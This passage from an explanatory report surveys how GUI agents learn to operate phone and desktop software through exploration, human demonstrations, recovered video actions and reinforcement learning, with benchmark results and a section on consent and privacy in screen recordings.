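Some functions, such as dragging across an exact phrase or tracing the outline of an object in a photo, need more precision than clicking a button. Liu and colleagues prepared a set of action patterns for these by hand. The pattern for tracing an outline uses a separate image model to find the object's edge, then clicks a series of points along it. If an error occurs during exploration, the feedback model can suggest one of these patterns, and the agent keeps it as a skill only if it works.

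### The test against earlier agents and practised people

Liu and colleagues created OSExpert-Eval, a test of 113 tasks. Of these, 30 are long tasks that combine several functions, 50 use interfaces that agents have probably rarely encountered, and 33 need precise movements. The unfamiliar interfaces are MiniWord, which has unusual icons and layouts, and Tableau Public, a web program for making charts. A practised person needs fewer than ten steps for most tasks and 14 for the longest. Agents could take up to 30 steps.

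The table gives success rates and average times in seconds for the version of OSExpert that used Qwen-3-VL-8B both to explore programs and to carry out tasks. The "best earlier agent" in each row is whichever of five earlier agents did best on that row.

| Tasks | Number | Best earlier agent | OSExpert | OSExpert's time | Time without early stopping | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
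| Long, GIMP | 6 | 6% | 33% | 32 | 84 | 18 |
| Long, LibreOffice | 24 | 8% | 29% | 29 | 91 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar, Tableau | 20 | 5% | 25% | 28 | 75 | 16 |
| Unfamiliar, MiniWord | 30 | 6% | 37% | 41 | 84 | 48 |
| Precise, GIMP | 14 | 7% | 28% | 35 | 61 | 22 |
| Precise, LibreOffice | 19 | 10% | 26% | 39 | 82 | 11 |

At these rates, OSExpert completed about 34 of the 113 tasks, while the two strongest earlier agents, CoAct-1 and Agent-S3, completed about six each. Exploring with GPT-5 and a specialized action model raised the score on long LibreOffice tasks from 29% to 31% and left the other scores unchanged. So a small model that anyone can download could explore these programs about as usefully as a much larger one.

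OSExpert's average times include failed attempts, and it failed about 70% of the tasks. Its averages are close to people's, and shorter in MiniWord, but an agent can shorten its average by giving up early. The people had practised these tasks beforehand, and their times are for doing the work.

OSExpert saved time mostly by checking for known failures and giving up early. Without this check, it took 61 to 91 seconds per task. The check saved 26 to 62 seconds, whereas writing the plan at once saved 2 to 14. Agent-S3 took 10 to 21 minutes per task and nearly always failed, and a user would rather hear after half a minute that OSExpert can't do something than wait that long for a failure.

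Early stopping is risky, though, because a recorded failure may reflect the explorer's limits more than the program's, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A better model using the same collection would refuse tasks that it could do. The agent could also match a feasible request to the wrong failure. Liu and colleagues report times for the version without the check but not its success rate, so it is unclear whether OSExpert stopped early on any tasks that it would have completed.

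### How much of the gain came from exploring

The five earlier agents included two small open models and an OpenAI model from early 2025, so beating them is unremarkable in late 2026. A fairer comparison is with Qwen-3-VL-8B, the model OSExpert used, which completed about three of the 113 tasks on its own. OSExpert completed about 27 using only what it had learned from exploration. The handmade action patterns added another seven, mostly on tasks that needed precise movements, so they explain only a minor part of the gain.

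A more serious objection is that Liu and colleagues limited the search in GIMP and LibreOffice to the parts of the program most relevant to the later tasks. The agent did not read the tasks, but somebody who knew them chose where it explored. Some of a real user's requests would fall outside the explored menus.

MiniWord avoids this problem because the agent explored all of it, and OSExpert also did best on it. But the same people wrote the program, the tasks and the agent. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) later tested another system on OSExpert-Eval and had to leave out MiniWord because the files for checking its tasks were missing.

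On OSWorld's easier tasks, exploration barely helped. The success rate of Qwen-3-VL-8B went from 26.9% to 30.8% in GIMP, from 40.4% to 42.6% in the presentation program Impress, and from 30.4% to 34.7% in Writer. It stayed at 44.7% in the spreadsheet program Calc. OSWorld has so few tasks for each program that each of those gains amounts to one more completed task. Liu and colleagues explain that exploration mainly stops mistakes from piling up over many steps, and that OSWorld's tasks are mostly short.

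Newer models have also become much better at specialized software without exploring it first. In OS-Wizard's tests, GPT-5.5 completed 18.3% of a set of tasks in scientific programs, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol completed 42.6%. Exploration still helped a much smaller model, which went from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the 59.8% that people scored, after training on successful attempts that OS-Wizard had collected by exploring. Nobody seems to have run the strongest models of late 2026 on OSExpert-Eval, so its scores of 0 to 10% for earlier agents reflect only the models of 2025.

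### GUI-explorer learns from changes between screens

Almost a year before OSExpert, *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to phones. Its agent also explores depth-first, but it searches through small tasks that it sets for itself. To think of tasks, it reads the app's manifest, a file in which an Android developer declares the app's main parts. An entry called "PaymentActivity" indicates that the app has a payment screen, even if the agent hasn't found it yet. Using the manifest keeps the model from inventing functions that don't exist, but it also ties the method to mobile apps, because web pages and desktop programs have no such file.

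In GUI-explorer, as in AppAgent, GPT-4o writes notes by comparing the screens before and after each action. GUI-explorer discards the step if the two screens look nearly the same. It stores each note with a small picture of the control instead of an identifier, so the note can apply to the same icon on another screen or in another app. Exploring 46 apps produced just over 1,300 notes, about 28 per app.

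With these notes, GPT-4o completed 53.7% of the hardest single-app English tasks in SPA-Bench, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier agent. On AndroidWorld, GUI-explorer completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier agent. Removing the notes lowered the SPA-Bench score by 12.2 percentage points, which is a better measure of what exploration contributed than the comparison with earlier agents. Notes from exploring the AndroidWorld apps raised the SPA-Bench score by 4.3 points over having no notes, so some of the knowledge carried over to other apps.

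Xie and colleagues also estimated how often such notes are wrong, which the AppAgent experiments had not measured. They collected 500 controls from 43 apps and had people write keywords for what each one does. Given one screenshot and the list of screen elements, GPT-4o misjudged 18.2% of the controls. When it could also see the screen after the tap, it misjudged 13.4%, so an agent that writes notes this way would get roughly one in seven wrong.

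The notes also slowed the agent. Each step took about 66 seconds, including 28 seconds for the model to compare notes in pairs and rank them by usefulness.

### PhoneCLI turns screens into commands

GUI-explorer's model still has to read its notes and choose every tap. *PhoneCLI* (Jiang, Xu and Huang, 2026) doesn't use a model to get to the right page, which is the part of phone use that changes least. It gives an agent functions similar to those that developers write for Siri, but builds them from the outside, without the developer's help.

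A crawler opens the app and explores it breadth-first, tapping each control and recording which screen appears. It stops after 50 screens or three levels. A language model then describes the screens and controls. For each screen, PhoneCLI stores a sequence of actions that reaches it from a fresh start, with fixed coordinates and pauses. Mapping one app takes about ten minutes.

Suppose a user wants to pair a Bluetooth device. The model reads a compact list of the commands available in the Settings app and picks the one for pairing a new device. In a second request, the model checks that the command leads to a suitable page for the task. PhoneCLI then closes and reopens Settings, taps "Connected devices" and "Pair new device" without checking the screens in between, and hands over to the model on the Bluetooth page. It also compares this page with the recorded one, and if they are clearly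 unrelated, it restarts the app and lets the model do the whole task in the ordinary way.

Jiang and colleagues tested PhoneCLI on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, with three models. Qwen3.7-Plus improved from 50.7% to 63.0%, and GLM-4.6V from 41.3% to 44.5%. Kimi-K3, the strongest, went from 68.8% to 69.6%, a difference of one task. Strong models can evidently navigate common apps without help. PhoneCLI still saves them some money, since Kimi-K3 used 10% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed.

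Another test gave Qwen3.7-Plus the map only as text in its prompt. The model completed 55.1% of the tasks, so running the commands automatically accounted for more of the gain than the information in the map did. In the Calendar app, the text version completed none of the 14 tasks and the full system completed four.

With Qwen3.7-Plus, PhoneCLI completed 27 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but it failed ten that the ordinary agent had completed. Jiang and colleagues attribute six of these losses mainly to problems introduced by choosing commands, such as a command leading to the wrong screen, and the other four to chance. This analysis contradicts their claim that the method "can only help" because it falls back on the ordinary agent whenever a command fails.

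A bigger map can lower the agent's success rate. In the Settings app, the rate rose from 87.0% with a map of ten screens to 95.7% with 50, then fell to 78.3% with 100. Clock followed the same pattern. The list of commands had grown from about 130 tokens to 3,500, and the model picked the wrong command more often. Exploring every function of a program, as OSExpert sets out to do, therefore helps only if the agent can still find the right entry. These results come from single runs on two apps, so the best map size could easily differ elsewhere.

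Maps also go out of date. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks still took the same steps after an update. The others were affected by changes such as a renamed control or a moved entry point. PhoneCLI can rebuild a map in ten minutes, but somebody has to notice that it needs rebuilding. Han and colleagues instead train agents on explored paths they have deliberately damaged, so that an agent learns to decide whether to follow a stored path, use part of it, or ignore it.

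### When the same tap leads to different results

All of these systems record the result of taking an action on a given screen. But the result can also depend on state the screen doesn't show, including the clipboard and, as *ScreenSearch* (2026) notes of desktop software, permissions and modes. *UI-KOBE* (2026) checks whether it has reached a known screen by comparing a written description and then the screenshot, and neither would show what is on the clipboard.

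In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 800 pairs of situations to measure this problem in Android apps. The two situations in a pair have the same screen and the same next action, but different histories and therefore different results. In one pair, a person moves a file to another folder in the first history and cancels the move in the second. Both histories end at the same empty search box in the destination folder, but searching for the file finds it only after the first. Other pairs depend on copied text, the order of songs in a queue, or the time left on a timer.

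The benchmark tests world models, which predict the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action so that an agent can consider a tap before making it. The two cases in each pair have the same screen and action but different results, and the pair counts as correct only if the model predicts both. World models that receive only the screen and the action score 0%, whatever their size, because they make the same prediction for both cases.

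Giving the model the history helped less than one might expect. With the full record of earlier screens and actions, the world model Code2World-8B got 15.6% of the pairs right. With notes organized by the memory system of the phone agent Mobile-Agent-v2, it got 35.4%. When Liu, Jin and colleagues supplied the true hidden state, it got 86.5%, so the model could usually predict the result when given the facts but had trouble working them out from the history. Memories often recorded that one file had moved and that another move had been cancelled, but the model then gave the wrong file the new location. A small model trained to recover the hidden state brought the score to 77.4%.

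The problem seems to arise less often in everyday tasks. A GPT-5.4 agent using the same world model completed 58.6% of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, and 60.6% when the world model also received the recovered state, a difference of about two tasks.

PhoneCLI avoids much of the problem by storing only routes between pages, because the clipboard's contents seldom affect which page a menu opens. Its tests also made the problem less likely to appear, since the phone started every task in the same clean state. A person's own phone accumulates drafts, permissions and half-finished forms, and closing an app doesn't clear them.

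OSExpert records whole functions and is more likely to miss that a function depends on earlier work. It restarts the program before every step of its search, which makes the results consistent but these dependencies harder to detect. For example, if the agent tries Paste after a restart with nothing copied, nothing will happen. The feedback model may detect that the agent has to copy something first. If it doesn't, OSExpert could record pasting as a known failure, and the agent would not attempt it later.

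## How agents learn by watching people

A person copies something before pasting it, so a recording shows both steps in the right order. An agent exploring on its own might miss this sequence. Recordings also show which of a program's many functions people need. Researchers have used them at very different scales. An agent can read a description of one demonstration before it attempts a similar task, or a model can train on tens of thousands of recorded tasks or on YouTube tutorial videos.

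### One demonstration, rewritten as instructions

AppAgent's demonstration mode produces separate notes on the controls that a person touched. *LearnAct*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University and the phone maker vivo, describes a phone agent that keeps the whole sequence of steps. The researchers argue that no training set can cover the 1.68 million apps on Google Play. But people often repeat similar tasks in the apps they use, and could show an agent how to do them.

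Suppose the user of a smart-home app has recorded how to set the living-room lights to come on at 7 pm. The recording consists of screenshots and raw actions, such as a tap at (123, 456). As in AppAgent, a model compares the screens before and after each action, here with the tap marked on the screenshot. It then writes a sentence giving the screen, the action and its purpose. An example from the paper is "On Home Screen, tap 'Settings' icon, to access device configuration." The model also notes facts that a later step will need, such as a price the person is about to compare with another.

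Some days later, the user asks for the bedroom lights to come on at 10 pm, and LearnAct has to find the demonstration that will help. A small language model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. LearnAct then compares the vector of the new request, $e_i$, with the vector of each stored one, $e_j$:

$$\text{sim}(i, j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

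The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the requests have little in common. LearnAct picks the one, two or three demonstrations with the highest scores. The model that operates the phone gets the descriptions of those demonstrations, the current screenshot and a record of its own steps. It still has to find the bedroom on the screen because it doesn't replay the demonstrated taps.

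To test this, Liu, Chen and colleagues assembled a dataset called LearnGUI. Its 2,252 offline tasks are saved sequences of screenshots, and the agent has to predict what a person did on each screen. Each task comes with demonstrations of up to three similar tasks in the same app. The other 101 tasks are online, so the agent has to complete them on a live Android system. They come from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks that a later section describes. Liu, Chen and colleagues left out 15 that people found difficult and recorded a demonstration of each remaining task.

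The table shows how often three models matched the recorded action on 251 of the offline tasks.

| Model | No demonstration | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

With a demonstration picked at random, Gemini still reached 41.6%, so about two thirds of its gain from one demonstration didn't depend on finding a similar task. Gemini may have been learning how to give coordinates as much as how to use the app. On the tasks closest to their demonstrations, it chose the right type of action in 66.7% of steps without seeing one, but got the whole action right, including the place to tap, in only 14.6%. One demonstration raised these figures to 79.5% and 50.2%.

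A model can also match many single steps and still rarely finish a task. The average task takes 13 steps. If each step were an independent try, a model that is right 51.7% of the time would have about one chance in 5,000 of getting all 13 right. The real odds are better, since often more than one action would work, but Liu, Chen and colleagues left Gemini out of the online test because it had finished few tasks in preliminary runs.

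The other two models did improve on the live system. With one demonstration, Qwen2-VL's success rate rose from 9.9% to 21.1%, and UI-TARS's from 18.1% to 32.8%. These are large gains for small models, but part of them may have other causes. The collection held a recording of every task in the test, so the agent may have retrieved a demonstration of the same task with different names or dates. Both models had also trained on LearnGUI's offline tasks, which would explain part of the gain if the versions tested without demonstrations had not.

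### How close the demonstration has to be

Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted the offline tests by how closely their screens and actions resembled those in the demonstration. In a smart-home app, dimming two different lamps involves similar screens and actions. Scheduling the lights and scheduling the thermostat involve similar actions on different screens. The table gives the gain from one demonstration, in percentage points.

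| Screens | Actions | Tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B | UI-TARS-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 37 | 35.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Similar | Different | 49 | 33.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Different | Similar | 56 | 30.5 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different | Different | 109 | 29.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

All three models gained most when the demonstration's screens and actions were both similar to the task's, and least when neither was. UI-TARS gained more than twice as much in the best case as in the worst. Gemini benefited much more from having any demonstration than from having a similar one. The differences were limited, since every demonstration came from the same app as the task and screen similarity averaged 0.87 out of 1. The experiment therefore can't show whether a demonstration in one app helps in another.

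Some of the more striking figures are unreliable. UI-TARS gained 13.9 points with three demonstrations on the most similar tasks, but that group had only ten tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that two demonstrations improved Qwen2-VL's choice of action type by 67 points or more, and suggest a threshold effect. But on the most similar tasks, the model's accuracy was 86.0% with one demonstration and 85.0% with two, so the jump must come from the baseline used for comparison.

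Later systems are meant to make a demonstration useful for tasks that differ in detail from the one shown. *UI-Mate* (2026) has a model label each recorded step with what was on the screen, what the person intended, what they did and how to find the control by eye. The model then divides the recording into a few subtasks, each with a condition that the agent can check. During a new task, the agent gets only a summary of the finished, current and coming subtasks, with no coordinates or individual clicks, so it has to work from the live screen. Some of the demonstrations come from a stronger agent rather than a person.

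A summary can leave out important details. *Work2Skill* (2026) lets an agent go back to the recorded clicks, screenshots and accessibility data while it writes and revises a reusable skill.

### Training on recorded computer use

A demonstration in the prompt helps with tasks like the one it shows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, used demonstrations to change a model's weights so that it would be better at operating desktop programs in general. The researchers came from the University of Hong Kong, several other universities and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. About 12,000 tasks are from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

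The people who made the recordings chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 programs and websites. A tool running in the background on their computers recorded the screen, mouse, keyboard and accessibility tree. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. They accepted recordings that contained mistakes, which turned out to be useful.

A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of events, because each mouse movement of a few pixels is recorded separately. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that merge these events into actions an agent can take. Single key presses become a string of text, Control and C become one keyboard shortcut, and a series of wheel movements becomes one scroll.

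Each action then needs a screenshot from just before it. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that picture could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to before the mouse began to move and take the last frame that looked different.

The result is a long list of screens, each with the action that a person took on it. Training a model to reproduce those actions is called imitation learning, or behavior cloning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, who also train on AgentNet, write the objective as

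$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid u, s_t, h_t)$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $s_t$ is the screenshot at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history of earlier steps and $a_t$ is the action the person took. The model's weights, $\theta$, determine the probability it gives to that action. If a person clicked Insert and the model gives that click a probability of 0.2, the step adds 1.61 to the loss $\mathcal{L}$, compared with 0.22 at a probability of 0.8. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, which makes the recorded actions more likely.

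Training a model only on recordings of people worked badly. Wang and colleagues trained one on about 27,000 recordings, including some that Moonshot AI did not release, and it completed 4.4% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark.

### Reasons added afterwards

A recording shows what a person did but seldom why. For example, it contains the click on Insert, but not the thought that the option to add a table is probably in that menu. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing thoughts. For each step, they gave Claude the goal, the earlier steps, the action and the screenshots, with a red mark where the person had clicked.

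Claude also checked whether each step was correct and necessary. The training leaves out steps that were wrong or unnecessary, but the reasoning for the next step can mention the mistake and explain how to correct it. The trained agent sometimes noticed and corrected its own mistakes too. In one test, it had to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop, but it went to Chrome's online store and then to a sign-in page. There it reasoned that a local extension shouldn't require an account, went back, and found the setting that allows local files.

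In a comparison on 17,000 recordings, this style of reasoning led to a success rate of 15.3%, compared with 11.5% for a shorter style that left out reflection on mistakes. The full method, which also mixed in general text and images, reached 18.5%. About the same number of recordings had produced 4.4% without it.

Larger models did better. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, with up to 100 steps per task.

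| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without this training | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |

OpenCUA-72B was the best open model at the time. Its training data included recordings of people and 8,000 attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. These scores are now out of date, but they showed that training on recorded behavior could turn a model that almost never finished a desktop task into one that finished nearly half.

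One weakness of this reasoning is that Claude was given the action before it wrote the reason. A person may open a long series of menus because they don't know the keyboard shortcut. Claude can still write a sensible justification for using the menus, and the model will learn both the slow route and the justification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the people they recorded did not always know the best way to do a task.

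People can also have personal reasons for what they choose. Two people who ask for dinner may want different restaurants, and a list of steps doesn't explain the choice. In *Quick on the Uptake*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one model to extract the procedure from a user's demonstrations and another to build up a list of habits, such as a taste for spicy food or a preference for nearby restaurants. When the user makes a vague request, a smaller model rewrites it to include the relevant habits before the phone agent starts.

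Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the action that a particular user would have chosen. Their method raised this share by an average of 9.88 percentage points across ten agents. With GPT-4o and Chinese-speaking users, the share rose from 31.1% to 46.3%. But only nine of the 40 users were real. A language model generated the other 31 and adapted the real users' recordings to them. Wu and colleagues also encouraged the real users to do tasks in ways that brought out their preferences, so ordinary people's habits would probably be harder for an agent to detect.

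### Recovering clicks from video

AgentNet took six months to record, whereas YouTube already has an enormous number of demonstrations in its software tutorials, and the narrator often explains the reason for a step. But the videos don't include a record of the clicks and keystrokes, so there is no action $a_t$ to train on. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work out the missing actions.

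An inverse dynamics module is a model that infers which action a person took from the screens before and after it. It is called inverse because a program's dynamics run the other way, from a screen and an action to the next screen. If the pointer is on Insert in one frame and the Insert menu is open in the next, the person probably clicked there. Inferring an action is easier than deciding what to do, because the video already shows the result.

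Lu and colleagues trained the module on 154 hours of OpenCUA's recordings, which pair video with an exact log of the mouse and keyboard. One model learned to find each action in a video and mark its type, start and end. A second learned to infer the action's details from that short clip, such as the coordinates of a click or the typed text. GPT-5 then wrote a reason for each step, using the screens and a transcript of what the narrator said in the minute before and after.

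The table shows how well the two models did. Lu and colleagues computed the first two columns from 23 hours of recordings with 20,282 known actions. A detection counted if it had the right type and overlapped with the real action at all. For the last column, people judged whether each of 500 actions inferred from YouTube videos would plausibly have caused the change on the screen.

| Action | Real actions detected | Detections that were real | Details judged correct |
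|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| Typing | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| Single key press | 8% | 40% | 36% |
| All | 70% | 88% | 66% |

If the two overall rates can be multiplied, the system recovers about 46% of all actions correctly (0.70 × 0.66). It does worst on key presses because they leave so little trace. When a narrator types a search and presses Enter, the data will usually contain the typing and the page of results but not the key press between them.

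Lu and colleagues applied the method to 39,000 videos and obtained 1.52 million steps. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on these noisy steps and then on a cleaner set of human demonstrations. When allowed up to 50 steps per task, it completed 15.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 9.3% for the same model trained on the clean demonstrations alone. With half of the video data, it completed 13.3%, so more video would probably have helped.

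The model with video training also improved when the limit rose from 20 steps to 50, scoring 15.8% instead of 14.1%, while the other model stayed at 9.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that long videos teach a model to persist and correct its errors. That may be so, but the improvement amounts to about six tasks.

Careful recordings are still needed alongside video. OpenCUA-7B, which started from the same model as VideoAgentTrek, completed 28.1% of the tasks within 50 steps, although it had several times as much training. VideoAgentTrek also depends on OpenCUA's recordings, both to learn how to infer actions and for much of its clean data.

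Other projects reduce that dependence. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains its inverse model on about 600,000 pairs of screens from automatically generated interactions, so the action behind each pair is known. *CUA-Suite* (2026) records experts' screens together with the path of the cursor, so their actions don't have to be guessed. Its videos total about 55 hours and cover 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, or about 20 seconds per task. The models it evaluates still have the most trouble with grounding.

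Liu, Li and colleagues train the agent itself on the inverse problem. Before the usual imitation training, their model learns to infer the action from two screens and to predict the next screen, as a world model does. They took 320,000 such examples from AgentNet. This extra stage raised the share of correct steps on AgentNet's own test by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest gain came partly from wider coverage, since that model had otherwise trained only on Ubuntu and the test uses Windows and macOS. But the score still rose by 2.4 points when both stages used the same 18,000 recordings, so the extra stage evidently helped the model learn more from the same data. On two phone datasets, the gains were below one point.

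### Who agreed to the recording

A recording of somebody's screen can include messages, passwords and bank details, and much of this may belong to other people. The OpenCUA project took more care over this than most. Everyone who recorded their screen signed a consent form that described what the tool would capture and forbade recording private information. Nothing left their computers until they uploaded it, and they could first review the video, the actions and the accessibility data. Project members then checked each task, GPT-4o checked it again, and the project rejected any task that contained private information.

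The automatic check tended to overstate how sensitive recordings were. It sometimes rated a recording as highly sensitive because a password field was visible, even if the field was empty, so people had to correct its ratings. The check also sent a description of the person's actions to OpenAI, one of two outside companies whose models processed the material. A consent form can cover this only for the person who signs it, not for a colleague whose email is open on the screen.

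Consent also affects what the data contain. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentNet is missing people who understood the risks and declined, and they accept this bias as a consequence of asking for consent. The people who agreed made about ten recordings an hour, for a total of around $20,000. If that sum covers the whole dataset, it comes to roughly $9 an hour.

Lu and colleagues don't report asking the makers of the YouTube videos for permission. Their published criteria for choosing videos include language, captions, age and picture quality, but not the creator's consent. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet tutorial to teach people may not have expected a company to extract every click as training data.

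Employers have access to far more behavior than either project. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) notes that office workers generate vast amounts of such data every day, and presents a desktop agent that learns from long, unedited recordings of people at work. In April 2026, Meta told its staff that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and that it would use the data only for this training.

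At first, Meta employees could not refuse. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites a report in The Verge that the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an employee there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. More than 1,500 people signed a petition. By early June, staff could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited by Toohey. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request.

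The collection then caused the kind of harm its critics had feared. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported on June 22 that sensitive data had been visible to the whole company. Meta paused the program but could not say for how long, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended. Token Runner notes that accounts conflict on whether Meta had trained any model on the data by then.

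The people who recorded AgentNet decided when to start, what to do and whether to upload the result. Meta's employees were recorded by default, and those who objected had to ask their employer for an exception. Meta had also announced in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, which probably made it harder to ask. Agents also see similar material on the screen while working on a user's own device, which a later section covers.

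### Screens that no demonstrator visited

Even a large, properly collected set of recordings contains few screens that follow a mistake, because people who know a program mostly reach the right screens. Suppose an agent clicks one row too low in a menu and opens a dialog that no demonstrator opened. The recordings contain no example of how to close that dialog, so the agent is more likely to make another mistake, which can lead to a screen even less like those in the recordings.

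Take a model that chooses wrongly on 1% of the screens in its training data. If it recovered at once from every mistake, it would make 0.2 mistakes on average in a task of 20 steps and 0.4 in a task of 40. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The expected number of mistakes in a task of $T$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right)$$

The expected number of mistakes is about 2.0 for a 20-step task and 7.2 for a 40-step task. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the mistakes by 3.7, whereas it would only double them if the agent recovered immediately from each one. When the error rate is small, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Researchers call these compounding errors.

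OpenCUA's agents behaved much as this account predicts. When a click had no effect, they often repeated it, sometimes until they ran out of steps. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 increased OpenCUA-72B's success rate only from 44.9% to 45.0%. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller model 16 times on the same tasks, with the randomness in its choices turned off. It completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the date, but those were enough to change the model's actions.

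Roboticists have the same problem, and their standard remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the trained model acts on its own, and an expert then gives the correct action for each situation the model reached. Those answers join the training data, and the cycle repeats, so the model learns what to do after its own mistakes. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), this reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the length of the task, which is also how errors grow for the model above that recovers at once.

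For a GUI agent, DAgger would require a person to review thousands of failed attempts and say what the agent should have done on each screen. Using OpenCUA's reflections on mistakes instead takes less work, but they cover only the mistakes people make, and a person rarely clicks the same unresponsive button 15 times, as an agent might.

Two projects from 2026 use the agent's own errors without asking a person to label them. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) lets a model attempt a task without help, then gives it written skills to help it continue from the screens it reached. The model trains on the continuations that worked. This raised three models' scores on OSWorld-Verified from just over 30% to more than 50%. The method helps little with difficult tasks, because the model seldom completes them even with the skills. It is also slow, because each attempt has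 to run again from the start.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) arranges many attempts at the same task in a tree that branches wherever the agent acted differently. A model looks for the point where a failed branch went wrong and draws advice from neighboring branches. The agent then returns to that point and tries to recover with the advice in its prompt. This produces examples of error recovery that no human recording would contain.

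Both methods need a great many attempts and a way to tell which ones succeeded. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an Alibaba system that can run tens of thousands of practice computers at once, using nearly 100,000 virtual processors. At that scale, a model that has learned the basics from people can go on to reinforcement learning.

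## How agents improve through scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, an agent practices on the screens that its own mistakes lead to. A program or another model scores its attempts, so people don't have to show it the right action on each screen. Most of the difficulty is in scoring the attempts correctly.

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that agents could learn to operate phones through scored attempts. It started with AutoUI, a small model trained on recordings of people, which completed 17.7% of a set of online shopping tasks. AutoUI then practiced on up to 64 emulated phones at once, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judging each attempt. After about 1,500 attempts, it completed 67.2% of the tasks. Failures to recover from mistakes fell more consistently than any other kind of failure. In one such failure, an agent trained on recordings accidentally turned on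 voice input and was still on that page when it ran out of steps. When Bai and colleagues stopped updating a trained model, its success rate declined over the following days as websites changed.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A score of 0 or 1 doesn't show whether a result was better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each result with the group's average. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, use groups of eight attempts and calculate

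$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the advantage.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to set an alarm for 6:30 and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A rarer success counts for more. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

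GRPO also limits how much one group of attempts can change the model. With Shang and colleagues' settings, if an answer had a probability of 0.20 before the update, GRPO stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.256.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing about the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

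$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success is 90% for a task the agent completes a quarter of the time, but only 8% for one it completes once in a hundred attempts. For the harder task, the other 92% of groups are wasted, and each can take up to 240 steps if attempts are limited to 30 steps.

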